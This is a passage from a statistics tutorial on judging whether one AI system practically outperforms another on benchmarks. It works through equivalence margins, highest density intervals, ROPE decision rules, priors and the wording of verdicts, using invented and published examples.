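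A real set of intervals shows how much room there can be. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, alter the internal activations of language models to make unsafe tool calls more or less frequent. They work out the alteration from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, which can come from the model itself or from a compressed copy of it. They then ask whether the source of the examples changes the effect. In the five comparisons where they applied an alteration, the observed differences were all below 2 points, but the intervals were much wider, and one reached 7.01 points. The number of comparisons that would count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin:

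| Margin | Intervals wholly inside the region |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 of 5 |
| 5 points | 3 of 5 |
| 6 points | 4 of 5 |
| 8 points | 5 of 5 |

Someone who had already seen these intervals could report that the source makes no difference by choosing a margin of 8 points. Bonás and colleagues instead state that their main, predefined comparisons establish neither superiority nor equivalence, and they label a separate analysis with an equivalence margin as exploratory. Readers should treat an equivalence verdict from an exploratory analysis as a hypothesis to test on new data.

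In the same study, Bonás and colleagues also set a limit before the final test, so they could not have chosen it to fit the final result. They ruled out any alteration that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by more than 5 points in a trial run. In the final test, on 914 other tasks, the largest drop was 2.84 points.

Brom and Weigang registered their 2-point margin in advance for one comparison, then kept it for all later comparisons of accuracy. They were not committed to it for the later ones, but reusing a margin leaves much less room for adjustment than choosing a new one each time.

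### Is the choice arbitrary?

Critics of the method often say that the margin is arbitrary. Kruschke replies that every other decision rule also needs a threshold, and that people have merely grown used to some of them. Some researchers want to lower the p-value threshold in the social sciences from 0.05 to 0.005, and physicists ask for a p-value below 0.0000003 before announcing a discovery. Researchers also disagree about the threshold for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Some accept a factor of 3, and others ask for 10.

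This is a fair answer to anyone who offers the p-value as the objective alternative, but it doesn't justify any particular margin. It also ignores that a whole field shares the 0.05 threshold, while margins vary from study to study. An author can therefore choose a margin without anybody noticing, whereas moving the threshold to 0.08 would attract attention. A margin is much easier to argue about, though. A hospital manager may have no opinion on whether 0.05 is strict enough, but can probably say whether one more correct result in a hundred is worth a new contract.

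Corani and colleagues suggest that analysts who are unsure of the limits show how the results change with the width of the region. On the small invented benchmark, where the interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points, A is practically better for any margin below 1.7 points, the comparison is undecided for margins from 1.7 to 6.3, and the systems are practically equivalent for margins above 6.3. The company that needs 1.2 points can therefore conclude that A is practically better, while a company that needs 3 points would find the comparison undecided.

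An author still has to name one main margin in advance. Otherwise, the author can put the most flattering verdict in the abstract and leave the full range of margins in an appendix. Lakens advises authors to state the region wherever they state the verdict, because readers learn very little from "no meaningful difference" without it.

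## What is a highest density interval, and how is it computed for a score difference?

The worked examples above compared the margin with a 95% confidence interval. Unlike a confidence interval, an interval from the posterior distribution gives the probability that the true difference lies inside it. But many intervals contain 95% of a posterior, because the excluded 5% can come from the bottom, the top, or both ends.

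The highest density interval, or HDI, is the one made up of the most credible values. Density is the height of the posterior curve at a given difference, and every value inside the HDI has a higher density than any value outside it. In symbols, with δ for the true difference and *p*(δ) for its posterior density,

$$\text{HDI}=\{\delta : p(\delta)\ge c\},\qquad\text{with } c \text{ chosen so that}\int_{p(\delta)\ge c}p(\delta)\,d\delta=0.95$$

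The HDI can be found by lowering a horizontal line onto the curve from above. At first the curve rises above the line only near its peak, but this range of differences widens as the line drops. When the range holds 95% of the area under the curve, the line is at height *c* and the range is the HDI.

If the curve has a single peak, the HDI is also the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the posterior. If the density were higher at one end of a 95% interval than at the other, sliding the interval slightly towards the higher end would gain more probability than it lost, and the analyst could trim the surplus to get a narrower interval. Mattos, Bosch and Olsson (2020), in *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions*, define the HDI as the narrowest such interval and call it the "highest posterior density interval".

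### Equal-tailed intervals and skewed posteriors

The main alternative to the highest density interval is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior on each side. The two intervals are identical when the posterior is symmetric with one peak, but they can differ noticeably when it is skewed.

Suppose a single system gets all 20 items of a small benchmark right. With a flat prior, the density of its true accuracy is proportional to the 20th power of that accuracy, so it is highest at 100%. The HDI runs from 86.7% to 100%. The equal-tailed interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. It therefore leaves out 100%, the most credible value, but includes 84%, which has only about 3% of the density at 100%.

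Makowski, Ben-Shachar and Lüdecke (2019) give a milder example in *bayestestR*, the paper introducing a software package of that name, using 100 draws from a skewed distribution. The 89% HDI runs from 0.11 to 6.05 and the 89% equal-tailed interval from 0.42 to 7.27, so the HDI is narrower by about an eighth. The equal-tailed interval has the advantage that its ends carry over when the analyst re-expresses the difference on another scale, whereas, according to bayestestR's *Highest Density Interval (HDI)*, the HDI changes.

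An HDI can also consist of several separate intervals. Suppose an analyst thinks that a vendor has either left a model alone or replaced it with one that scores about 8 points higher. After a few items, the posterior may still have one peak near 0 and another near 8. If the density between them drops below the cut-off, the HDI splits in two. *Highest (Posterior) Density Intervals* (Meredith and Kruschke, 2022) describes software that returns a single interval even then, unless the analyst requests separate ones. The single interval may include values between the peaks that are not credible. To find the separate intervals, the code of *hdi.density* sorts the densities from highest to lowest and adds them up until they reach 95% of the total, which gives the cut-off.

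This complication doesn't arise for paired right-or-wrong results with the flat prior on the four outcomes, because the posterior of the score difference then always has a single peak.

### Finding the interval from posterior samples

Analysts often have no formula for the posterior curve, only a long list of values that a computer has drawn from it at random. The procedure is then:

1. Sort the draws from smallest to largest.
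2. Take the first 95% of them and note the distance from the lowest to the highest.
3. Move this window up by one draw at a time, noting the distance at each position.
4. Keep the narrowest window.

Ten invented draws from a skewed posterior are enough to show the procedure for an 80% interval. In order, they are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 2.9, 3.8, 5.2 and 8.1. A window of eight draws has three possible positions:

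| Window | Draws left out | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 3.8 | two at the top | 3.4 |
| 0.7 to 5.2 | one at each end | 4.5 |
| 1.0 to 8.1 | two at the bottom | 7.1 |

The first window is the HDI, and the second is the equal-tailed interval.

For the small invented benchmark, the draws come from the Dirichlet posterior described earlier, whose parameters are each of the four counts plus one: 701 (both right), 91 (only A), 51 (only B) and 161 (neither). To make one draw, the computer generates four random numbers from gamma distributions with those shape parameters and divides each by their total. One draw might give 70.3%, 8.7%, 5.4% and 15.6% as a plausible set of true shares, so A's lead is 8.7 − 5.4 = 3.3 points. The computer repeats this 10,000 times, sorts the leads, and finds the narrowest of the 501 possible windows of 9,500 consecutive leads, which runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

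Here a formula provides a check. The parameters add up to 1,004, so the posterior mean of the difference is

$$\frac{91-51}{1{,}004}\approx 0.0398$$

or 3.98 points. The posterior standard deviation has nearly the same form as the standard error of the difference, with *s* = 142/1,004 for the share of disagreements and *d* = 40/1,004 for the difference:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s-d^2}{1{,}004+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1414-0.0016}{1{,}005}}\approx 0.0118$$

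The curve's standard deviation is 1.18 points. The curve is nearly normal, so its 95% HDI is about 3.98 ± 1.96 × 1.18, which again gives 1.7 to 6.3. It is slightly skewed, which shifts the equal-tailed interval from the HDI by about a hundredth of a point.

Some values inside the interval are more credible than others. The density is about seven times as high at the peak as at either end, so a true lead of 4 points is about seven times as credible as a lead of 1.7 or 6.3.

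On the large benchmark, the same calculation gives an HDI of about 0.16 to 1.04 points.

### How many draws, and why 89%?

Meredith and Kruschke recommend 10,000 independent draws for a 95% HDI. An 80% interval needs fewer and a 99% interval many more, because the ends of a wider interval lie farther out in the tails of the posterior, where draws are scarcer. By contrast, Mattos and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 200 independent draws are enough to estimate a posterior mean. Many samplers produce draws that resemble the ones just before them, so 10,000 such draws can be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

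The HDI needs more draws than the equal-tailed interval because many windows are almost equally narrow. On the small benchmark, shifting the interval by 0.1 points widens it by less than 0.02 points, so chance largely determines which window is narrowest. With 10,000 draws, each end of the HDI would typically be off by about 0.07 points, compared with about 0.03 for the equal-tailed interval. With 1,000 draws, the errors would be about 0.16 and 0.10.

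This instability is one reason some software has used 89% intervals instead of 95%. Makowski and colleagues made 89% the default in bayestestR because they considered it more stable and wanted to show that any such percentage is arbitrary. The package's change log (easystats, 2026) shows that the default rose to 95% in April 2021 and that the default interval type changed from HDI to equal-tailed in May 2022. According to bayestestR's *eti*, an advantage of 95% is that the wider interval makes analyses more conservative.

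ArviZ, a Python library, long reported a 94% HDI, also to remind users that the choice is arbitrary. Its newer versions report an 89% equal-tailed interval, according to a comment in mmm-framework's *Source code for mmm_framework.utils.arviz_compat*. An author who writes only "credible interval" could therefore mean any of these intervals.

The choice of percentage can matter when an end of the interval is close to the margin. On the large benchmark, the 95% HDI extends to 1.04 points, while the 89% HDI, from 0.24 to 0.96, stays below one point. An analyst should fix both the percentage and the margin in advance.

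### How far does the prior move the interval?

The flat prior has the same effect as adding four items to the benchmark, one with each outcome. These hardly matter on a benchmark with 1,000 real items, but they matter more on one with 50.

Suppose that on 50 items both systems are right on 34, only A on 5, only B on 3, and neither on 8. A again leads by 4 points. The table compares the flat prior with the sceptic's prior described earlier, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points:

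| Items | Observed difference | Flat prior: mean and 95% HDI | Sceptic's prior: mean and 95% HDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 3.7 (−8 to 15) | 0.4 (−3 to 4) |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 (1.7 to 6.3) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) |
| 20,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 (0.16 to 1.04) | 0.59 (0.16 to 1.03) |

The sceptic's HDI runs from −3.9 to 3.9 points before any data are collected. Fifty items barely change it, so the resulting interval mostly reflects the sceptic's prior beliefs. With 1,000 items, both analysts' intervals lie above zero.

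As a rule of thumb, Mattos and colleagues count a prior as informative, meaning that it noticeably affects the result, if the posterior standard deviation is more than a tenth of the prior standard deviation. The flat prior on the four outcomes implies a standard deviation of about 32 points for the score difference. The posterior standard deviation is 1.18 points at 1,000 items, well under a tenth of that, but 5.8 points at 50 items, almost a fifth. So even a flat prior counts as informative on the smallest of the three benchmarks, partly because it sets the expected rate of disagreement between the systems at half of all items, far more than for most pairs of good systems.

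A prior based on real evidence can improve a ranking. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated eight models answering 30 questions, changed each model slightly, and used results from the old versions as the prior for ranking the new ones. The true ranking changed in about 86% of these simulated updates. With only a few runs of the new versions, this prior gave a more accurate ranking than a uniform prior did. But when the prior contained as many as 16 old runs per question, the ranking became less accurate than with a uniform prior as new runs accumulated, because the old results still biased it toward the old order.

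An author who uses an informative prior should also report the result under a flat prior. If the two intervals fall on different sides of the margin, the benchmark evidence is too weak to settle the question for a reader with a different prior.

### Why two separate intervals are not enough

Published tables often give each system's score with its own interval, and readers compare the intervals by eye. Hariri and colleagues make this a formal rule: "do not declare a winner when intervals overlap". The rule is easy to apply but much stricter than it looks.

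Suppose that two scores are independent and have the same standard error, *e*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*e* either way, so the intervals separate only when the scores are at least

$$2\times 1.96\,e\approx 3.9\,e$$

apart. The standard error of the difference is not 2*e* but √2 × *e*, because the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at the same time. The interval for the difference therefore excludes zero once the gap exceeds

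$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\,e\approx 2.8\,e$$

If you only declare a difference when the two scores' separate intervals don't overlap, you are in effect using a p-value threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. You then need twice as many items to detect the same difference.

Pairing widens the contrast. On the small benchmark, the 95% interval for A's accuracy runs from 76.4% to 81.4% and the one for B's from 72.2% to 77.6%. They overlap, so the rule gives no winner, even though the HDI for the difference starts at 1.7 points. The smallest lead that each method would accept as different from zero is:

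| Method | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals must not overlap | 5.2 points | 1.13 points |
| Interval for the difference, ignoring the pairing | 3.7 points | 0.80 points |
| Interval for the paired difference | 2.3 points | 0.44 points |
| *Observed lead* | *4.0 points* | *0.60 points* |

On the small benchmark, the overlap rule would need about five times as many items as the paired interval to detect the same lead.

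Hariri and colleagues use a looser test than their own rule when they calculate rankings. They divide the gap between two models' scores by the standard error of the difference and accept the ranking if the result exceeds 1.645, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the ranking is right. If each model's score has a standard error of *e*, the gap only has to exceed 2.3*e*. In one simulation, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. Passing this test took about 199 runs per question, while separating the 95% intervals would have taken about 570.

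The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent. This is reasonable because it estimates how well each model does on a fixed set of questions, repeated many times, so the only noise comes from the runs, and one model's runs don't affect the other's. When the questions are a sample from a wider population, the analyst should use the paired results.

Someone who has only two published scores can still compute an interval for their difference. Bowyer and colleagues draw a value from each system's posterior, subtract one from the other, and repeat this a few thousand times. The result is a posterior for the difference, though it is wider than the posterior from paired data. This gives the analyst a single interval to compare with the margin, which is better than comparing the two systems' intervals by eye.

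### Where the normal approximation fails

With a thousand items, the HDI and the ordinary confidence interval are practically the same, so posterior draws matter mainly for smaller benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues argue in a position paper that many benchmarks are now much smaller. The mathematics competition AIME has 15 problems per paper, and MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning contests, has 75. Large benchmarks also often consist of small subtasks that people want to analyse separately.

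The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Twenty results may not be enough for this to hold. If a system gets 17, 18 or 19 of 20 items right, the upper end of its interval is above 100%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't show that the system is perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found both kinds of interval in real results on a 20-question test in which models spell out words with a separate tool for each letter, and on the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II.

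The same thing can happen to a score difference. If two systems give the same result on all 20 items, the normal interval for their difference runs from zero to zero. The consequences are worse for a comparison that uses a margin, because this interval fits inside any region of practical equivalence, however narrow. With the flat prior on the four outcomes, the HDI runs from −12.2 to 12.2 points, which is a much more sensible summary of 20 agreements.

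To measure how often such intervals miss the truth, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and size, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. Normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, the figure mentioned earlier, and less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size, as did the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula designed for proportions.

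In a second simulation, two models answered the same items, usually with positively correlated results. When there were few items, all of the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference contained the true difference too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the paired Bayesian interval here. To calculate it, they used a flat prior on each model's accuracy and a third prior on the correlation, rather than a flat prior on the four outcomes.

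These simulations favour the Bayesian intervals to some extent, because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior. When the prior matches in this way, a 95% Bayesian interval must contain the truth 95% of the time on average. As a fairer test, Bowyer and colleagues also made the prior wrong by keeping it flat while generating data from models that were nearly all good, nearly all poor or nearly all average. The Bayesian intervals for a single model were then too wide on small benchmarks, but this excess width shrank quickly as items were added, and coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal intervals. For paired comparisons, the normal and Bayesian intervals performed about equally well when the two models had equal accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals did better as the accuracies moved apart.

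Most of these coverage results are for equal-tailed intervals. Bowyer and colleagues checked HDIs only for the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of items, but deliberately don't give an exact size at which it becomes safe.

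## When can one system be said to outperform another in practice?

An analyst who has chosen a margin and computed the posterior distribution of the score difference still needs a rule for turning the two into a verdict. Kruschke's rule depends on where the 95% HDI lies relative to the region of practical equivalence:

- If the whole HDI lies above the region, A is practically better than B. If the whole HDI lies below it, B is practically better than A.
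- If the whole HDI lies inside the region, the systems are practically equivalent.
- In every other case, the comparison is undecided.

System A is therefore better in practice only if all of the most credible differences are large enough to matter, and the two systems are equivalent only if all of those differences are too small to matter. Kruschke, writing for psychologists, describes this as rejecting or accepting a "null value", which is a difference of zero when two systems are compared.

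### Six positions of the interval

Kruschke illustrates the rule with six arrangements of interval and region. The table gives an example of each, using a 2-point margin. Three of the intervals come from the invented benchmarks with 50, 1,000 and 20,000 items, and the other three are new.

| 95% HDI for A's lead, in points | Position | Contains zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5.0 | above the region | no | A practically better |
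| −0.6 to 0.9 | inside the region | yes | practically equivalent |
| 0.16 to 1.04 (20,000 items) | inside the region | no | practically equivalent |
| 1.7 to 6.3 (1,000 items) | across the upper limit | no | undecided |
| −0.8 to 2.9 | across the upper limit | yes | undecided |
| −8 to 15 (50 items) | across both limits | yes | undecided |

An ordinary significance test would show a significant difference for all three intervals (2.5 to 5.0, 0.16 to 1.04 and 1.7 to 6.3), but the HDI rule leads to a different conclusion for each.

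Fifty items are too few to tell whether A and B are practically equivalent or one is better. The interval from −8 to 15 contains the whole region of practical equivalence, but it also contains a 10-point lead for A and a 5-point lead for B.

### A real difference that is too small to matter

On the large benchmark, the interval from 0.16 to 1.04 excludes zero, so A is almost certainly better. The interval also lies well inside the region from −2 to +2, so the improvement is too small for anyone who needs 2 points.

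Accepting the null value in such a case means only that every credible value of A's lead is close enough to zero for the purpose the margin was chosen to serve. The best estimate of the lead is still 0.6 points, and Kruschke emphasizes that accepting the null value does not make zero a credible value.

*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares each language model's scores in the two languages. On 900 matched puzzles per model, significance tests found a difference for 4 of 12 models, the largest being 4.8 points. An equivalence test with a 10-point margin found all 12 models equivalent across the languages. The paper calls the four differences "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That description is precise, but the finding of equivalence depends heavily on the generous margin, which matches the tolerance used to set the puzzles' difficulty levels.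 A Korean speaker choosing a model might well care about 4.8 points.

Two numbers are enough to tell this situation apart from the others. *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* recommends reporting one measure of whether an effect exists and another of whether it is large enough to matter. These can be the probability that A is ahead and the share of the posterior inside the region of practical equivalence. With a 2-point margin, the large benchmark gives a 99.6% probability that A is ahead, with nearly 100% of the posterior inside the region. The small benchmark gives 99.96% and 4.6%.

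### Adding up probability instead of placing an interval

Benavoli and colleagues base their rule on the posterior probabilities that the true difference lies above, inside and below the region of practical equivalence. If one of these exceeds 95%, they draw the corresponding conclusion, and otherwise they draw none. On the squash-unstored dataset, they put the probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes at 78.8%, that the two are equivalent at 8.6%, and that naive Bayes is practically better at 12.6%, so the comparison is undecided. Peña and Herbold use the same 95% threshold for language models and say that one model "outperforms" another when it is met.

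The probabilities above and below the region should be considered separately. *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Schwaferts and Augustin, 2020) analyses a version of the rule that rejects equivalence whenever less than 5% of the posterior lies inside the region. On the 50-item benchmark with a margin of a quarter of a point, only about 3% lies inside, so this version would reject equivalence. But the probability that A is practically better is only about 72%, and the probability that B is practically better is about 25%. The region contains little probability because it is so narrow compared with the posterior, and the data provide little basis for choosing between the systems.

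### Testing direction and size separately

Huang proposes a more lenient rule for agent leaderboards. System A is a practical winner if the 95% interval for its lead is entirely above zero and the estimated lead is at least as large as the margin. The rule uses the interval only to establish which system is ahead, and uses the single best estimate to judge whether the lead is large enough.

Suppose only A is right on 320 of 4,000 items and only B is right on 240, so A leads by exactly 2.0 points. The interval for the true lead runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, so with a 2-point margin A is a practical winner under Huang's rule. Yet the true lead is about as likely to be below 2 points as above.

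Medical researchers have used similar criteria. Vach and Gladstone (2013), in *A framework to assess the impact of applying formal criteria*, examine two popular ways of checking whether a treatment effect is large enough to matter. One compares the estimated effect with a threshold, and the other compares the lower end of the effect's confidence interval with a threshold. They show the two are equivalent in large samples. On a benchmark with a thousand items, though, the estimate and the lower end can be more than 2 points apart.

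*Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, an overview for doctors, says that a treatment with a better than 50% chance of exceeding the smallest important effect might be of "potential benefit". It regards this as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for recommending the treatment. Likewise, only just satisfying Huang's rule may not be enough to recommend a system.

Huang's rule has no category for equivalence. A comparison counts as "underpowered" if the interval includes zero or the estimated lead is below the margin. With a 2-point margin, that label would apply to the large benchmark, even though its 20,000 items leave no reasonable doubt that the lead is below the margin. Huang acknowledges that the label does not mean more data would change the conclusion, but many readers will take it that way, so "no practical winner" would be clearer.

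### Where the three rules disagree

The table applies the three rules to the invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark and margin | Probability that A's lead exceeds the margin | HDI rule | Probability rule | Huang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 point | 99.5% | A practically better | A practically better | A practically better |
| 1,000 items, 2 points | 95.4% | undecided | A practically better | A practically better |
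| 4,000 items, 2 points | 50% | undecided | undecided | A practically better |
| 20,000 items, 1 point | 3.7% | undecided | practically equivalent | no winner |
| 20,000 items, 2 points | 0% | practically equivalent | practically equivalent | no winner |

With 1,000 items and a 2-point margin, the 95% HDI starts at 1.7 points, so the HDI rule is inconclusive. But 95.4% of the posterior lies above 2 points, which just meets the probability rule's 95% threshold. The HDI rule is stricter because, if the posterior is symmetric, 2.5% of it lies below the 95% HDI. About 97.5% of the posterior must therefore lie above the margin for the whole interval to do so.

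Similarly, with 20,000 items and a 1-point margin, about 96.3% of the posterior lies inside the region, but the HDI extends to 1.04. Because the posterior is close to one limit of the region, the HDI rule again requires about 97.5% of it to lie inside. When the posterior is centred on zero, 95% is enough because both tails count equally. The HDI rule therefore requires more evidence of equivalence when A has a small lead than when the systems are level.

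Any verdict of "practically better" or "practically equivalent" under the HDI rule also holds under the probability rule, because a range that contains the whole 95% HDI must hold at least 95% of the posterior probability. The probability rule can also give a verdict when the HDI rule does not. An analyst who sees both results could pick the more convenient one, so analysts should fix both the rule and the margin in advance.

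### Where the 95% comes from

Benavoli and colleagues show that their threshold follows from a table of losses. A correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs 20, and giving no verdict costs 1. The last column of this table gives the expected loss of each verdict on the small benchmark with a 2-point margin:

| Verdict | Loss if A is practically better | Loss if they are equivalent | Loss if B is practically better | Expected loss |
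|---|---|---|---|---|
| A practically better | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Practically equivalent | 20 | 0 | 20 | 19.1 |
| B practically better | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Undecided | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The verdict "A practically better" has a 4.6% probability of being wrong, so its expected loss is 20 × 0.046 = 0.92. This is slightly less than the loss from giving no verdict, so the analyst should declare A practically better.

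In general, let *w* be the cost of a wrong verdict, *u* the cost of leaving the comparison undecided, and *p* the probability that the verdict is right. Giving the verdict is worthwhile if

$$w\,(1-p)<u,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>1-\frac{u}{w}$$

If the loss from a wrong verdict is *w* = 20 and the loss from giving no verdict is *u* = 1, the threshold for giving a verdict is 95%. Raising *w* to 40 raises the threshold to 97.5%, and reducing *w* to 5 lowers it to 80%. On the small benchmark, the verdict changes when *w* is about 22 times *u*.

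For a symmetric posterior close to the margin, an analyst who uses the HDI rule acts as though a wrong verdict were 40 times as bad as no verdict, compared with 20 times under the other rule. That could be sensible for a company about to sign a long contract, but it would be too cautious for a developer who can switch back the next day.

Some users can't postpone the choice. For a company that must either move to A or keep B, Schwaferts and Augustin derive the threshold from the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. If moving wrongly is *r* times as costly as staying wrongly, the company should move when the probability that A's lead exceeds the margin is above

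$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad (*r* = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% when *r* = 3 and 95% when *r* = 19. A company that knows only that *r* is between 1 and 3 should move if the probability is above 75%, stay if it is below 50%, and look for more information if it is in between. The usual rule of 95% and 5% fits an analyst who knows only that neither mistake is more than 19 times as bad as the other. Schwaferts and Augustin call that range arbitrary and advise analysts to replace it with whatever they know about the decision.

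These calculations treat every lead below the margin as equally bad, but a company that needs 2 points and gets 1.9 loses very little. Most of the 4.6% risk on the small benchmark is the risk of a small shortfall, since the probability that A's lead is below 1 point is only about 0.5%. If the benefit grows in proportion to the lead and the margin is the break-even point, a company that cares only about average profit should compare the expected lead with the margin, which partly justifies Huang's use of the estimate.

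The HDI rule is harder to justify in terms of practical consequences. Schwaferts and Augustin find loss functions that lead to it, but these depend only on whether the analyst finds the right interval and correctly describes its position relative to the region of practical equivalence. They call this foundation "rather artificial".

*On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* (2025) argues that the HDI rule minimises expected loss as the sample grows without limit. But the paper's loss function penalises false verdicts based on where the HDI lies rather than where the true value lies, so nobody who follows the rule can incur these penalties. The proof also assumes that a 95% HDI will eventually be certain to contain the true value, but even with a correct prior and unlimited data, the interval misses it about 5% of the time.

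The paper's simulations compare two groups of up to 150 people each, with a region of practical equivalence of ±0.2 standard deviations. When there was no effect, the average posterior probability that the effect lay inside the region stayed below 95% at every sample size. The loss from remaining undecided therefore made up most of the total loss, and analysts should consider it as carefully as the loss from a wrong decision.

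### What a verdict depends on

Benavoli and colleagues argue that analysts who have these probabilities "need not think in terms of Type-I errors", meaning false findings of a difference. But a verdict based on the probabilities is informal in that it depends on one posterior, under a chosen model, prior and margin, and has no guaranteed long-run error rate.

The 95.4% probability on the small benchmark assumes a flat prior and independent items. With the sceptic's prior from earlier, it falls to about 83%, and the probability rule becomes inconclusive. If the items came in related groups that made the standard error 50% larger, the probability under the flat prior would be about 87%.

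*Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) tests how well language models write code for analysing electricity grids. With a 5-point margin fixed in advance, resampling individual tasks showed that the open-weight model Llama-70B was equivalent to DeepSeek-Flash, and GPT-OSS-120B to GPT-5.4-mini. But many tasks come from shared templates, and resampling whole templates did not establish equivalence.

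Suppose that A's true lead is exactly 2 points, which does not exceed the margin, and that the systems disagree on 14% of items. On repeated samples of 1,000 items, with a flat prior, the HDI rule would wrongly declare A practically better about 2.5% of the time, the probability rule about 5%, and Huang's rule about 40%. The first two figures are low because the posterior closely matches a confidence interval here. A different prior, or items that are not independent, would change them.

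Huang ran 300 simulations in which the true gap was below the 2-point margin, and the procedure returned the correct label in 95.7% of them. That accuracy is much better than the 40% error rate might suggest, but the error rate depends on how far the true gap is below the margin, and a gap of exactly 2 points is the hardest to label correctly.

### How to word the claim

Kruschke prefers that people avoid yes-or-no verdicts where they can, because these encourage them to ignore the size and uncertainty of a difference. He adds, in a textbook passage quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, that no such decision captures everything known about the quantity. Benavoli and colleagues agree that automatic verdicts bring back some of the black-and-white thinking they criticise in significance tests, but find such verdicts convenient when making many comparisons.

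When a verdict is necessary, Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, insists that it should never appear without the estimate and its interval. A reader who has these can apply a different rule or margin. Here are possible wordings for the invented benchmarks, using the HDI rule:

| Verdict | Supported wording | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Practically better (1,000 items, 1-point margin) | "A scored 4.0 points higher than B (95% HDI 1.7 to 6.3). The whole interval is above our 1-point margin, so we judge A practically better on problems of this kind." | "A is 4 points better than B, with 95% certainty." |
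| Practically equivalent (20,000 items, 2-point margin) | "A scored 0.6 points higher than B (95% HDI 0.16 to 1.04). A is very probably more accurate, but by less than our 2-point margin." | "A and B are equally accurate." |
| Undecided (1,000 items, 2-point margin) | "A scored 4.0 points higher than B (95% HDI 1.7 to 6.3). A is very probably more accurate, but its lead may be less than our 2-point margin." | "A is not meaningfully better than B." |

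The overstatement in the top row applies the 95% to the claim that A leads by at least 4 points, but the probability of that is only about 50%. "Equally accurate" contradicts an interval that excludes zero. Describing A as "not meaningfully better" treats a lack of evidence as a finding, even though 95.4% of the posterior lies above the margin.

Anyone reporting the verdict also has to state how many items there were and what they represent, which versions of the systems were compared, the prior, the decision rule, and who set the margin, when and why. Kruschke asks authors to report whether the decision changes under other reasonable priors. Authors often omit such details. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian articles in which about 56% did not fully specify the prior and 88% did not test how much it affected the results.

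Schwaferts and Augustin recommend naming the real actions being considered instead of writing "accept the null value". Readers can check "the company should keep B" more easily than "the systems are practically equivalent", because they can ask whether the margin suits that decision.

Benavoli and colleagues quote a paper that concludes, "at the 90% confidence level", that its method "is able to significantly outperform the other approaches". Readers could easily mistake the confidence level for the probability that the method is better, and a statistically significant gain for a useful one. The quoted paper could have reported the estimated gain, its interval and a margin of practical equivalence.

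Short labels in tables can mislead too. In the electricity-grid study, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.5 points lower than Claude Haiku, with an interval from 1.45 to 5.55 points lower, and the table labels this result "not equiv". The interval crosses the 5-point limit, so the data show neither equivalence nor a practical difference. "Equivalence not established" would avoid the ambiguity. The paper's main text more carefully limits its claim to the models and conditions tested and "stops short of a claim of universal parity".

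*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on current Australian clinical policy, is a good example of how to report an unresolved ranking. Among the models it accessed through a standard API, the top five scored between 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro) and 82.2% (Claude Fable 5) on about 136 items. Neither of its two statistical methods separates any pair of the five, so the paper concludes that "no order among them is supported". It does not call the five models equal, which would be hard to justify when their scores differ by up to 10.5 points.

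Authors who don't know their readers' margins can report the smallest margin for which the data would support equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this when measuring how well language models can report on their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, it reports how far from chance the result could plausibly be, rather than whether it differs from chance at all. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated departure from chance, for a test at the 5% level. On the large invented benchmark, the same formula gives 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.22, or about 0.97 points. The slightly stricter HDI rule gives 1.04. From either figure, a reader who needs a 2-point gain can tell that A's lead is too small, but one who needs half a point can't yet tell whether it is large enough.

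## Is the highest density interval the right interval to hold against the margin?

The HDI rule treats the differences with the highest posterior density as the most credible. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, object that density depends on the scale used to express the result. Two analysts with the same data, model and prior can therefore reach different verdicts if they use different scales.

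Their example is a hamster whose three owners have trained it to smell whether cheese is safe to eat. It judges 32 of 47 pieces correctly. The owners all start from a flat prior on its accuracy and agree that anything from 47% to 53% is practically equivalent to guessing. One reports the result as a probability of success, another as odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure), and the third as the logarithm of the odds.

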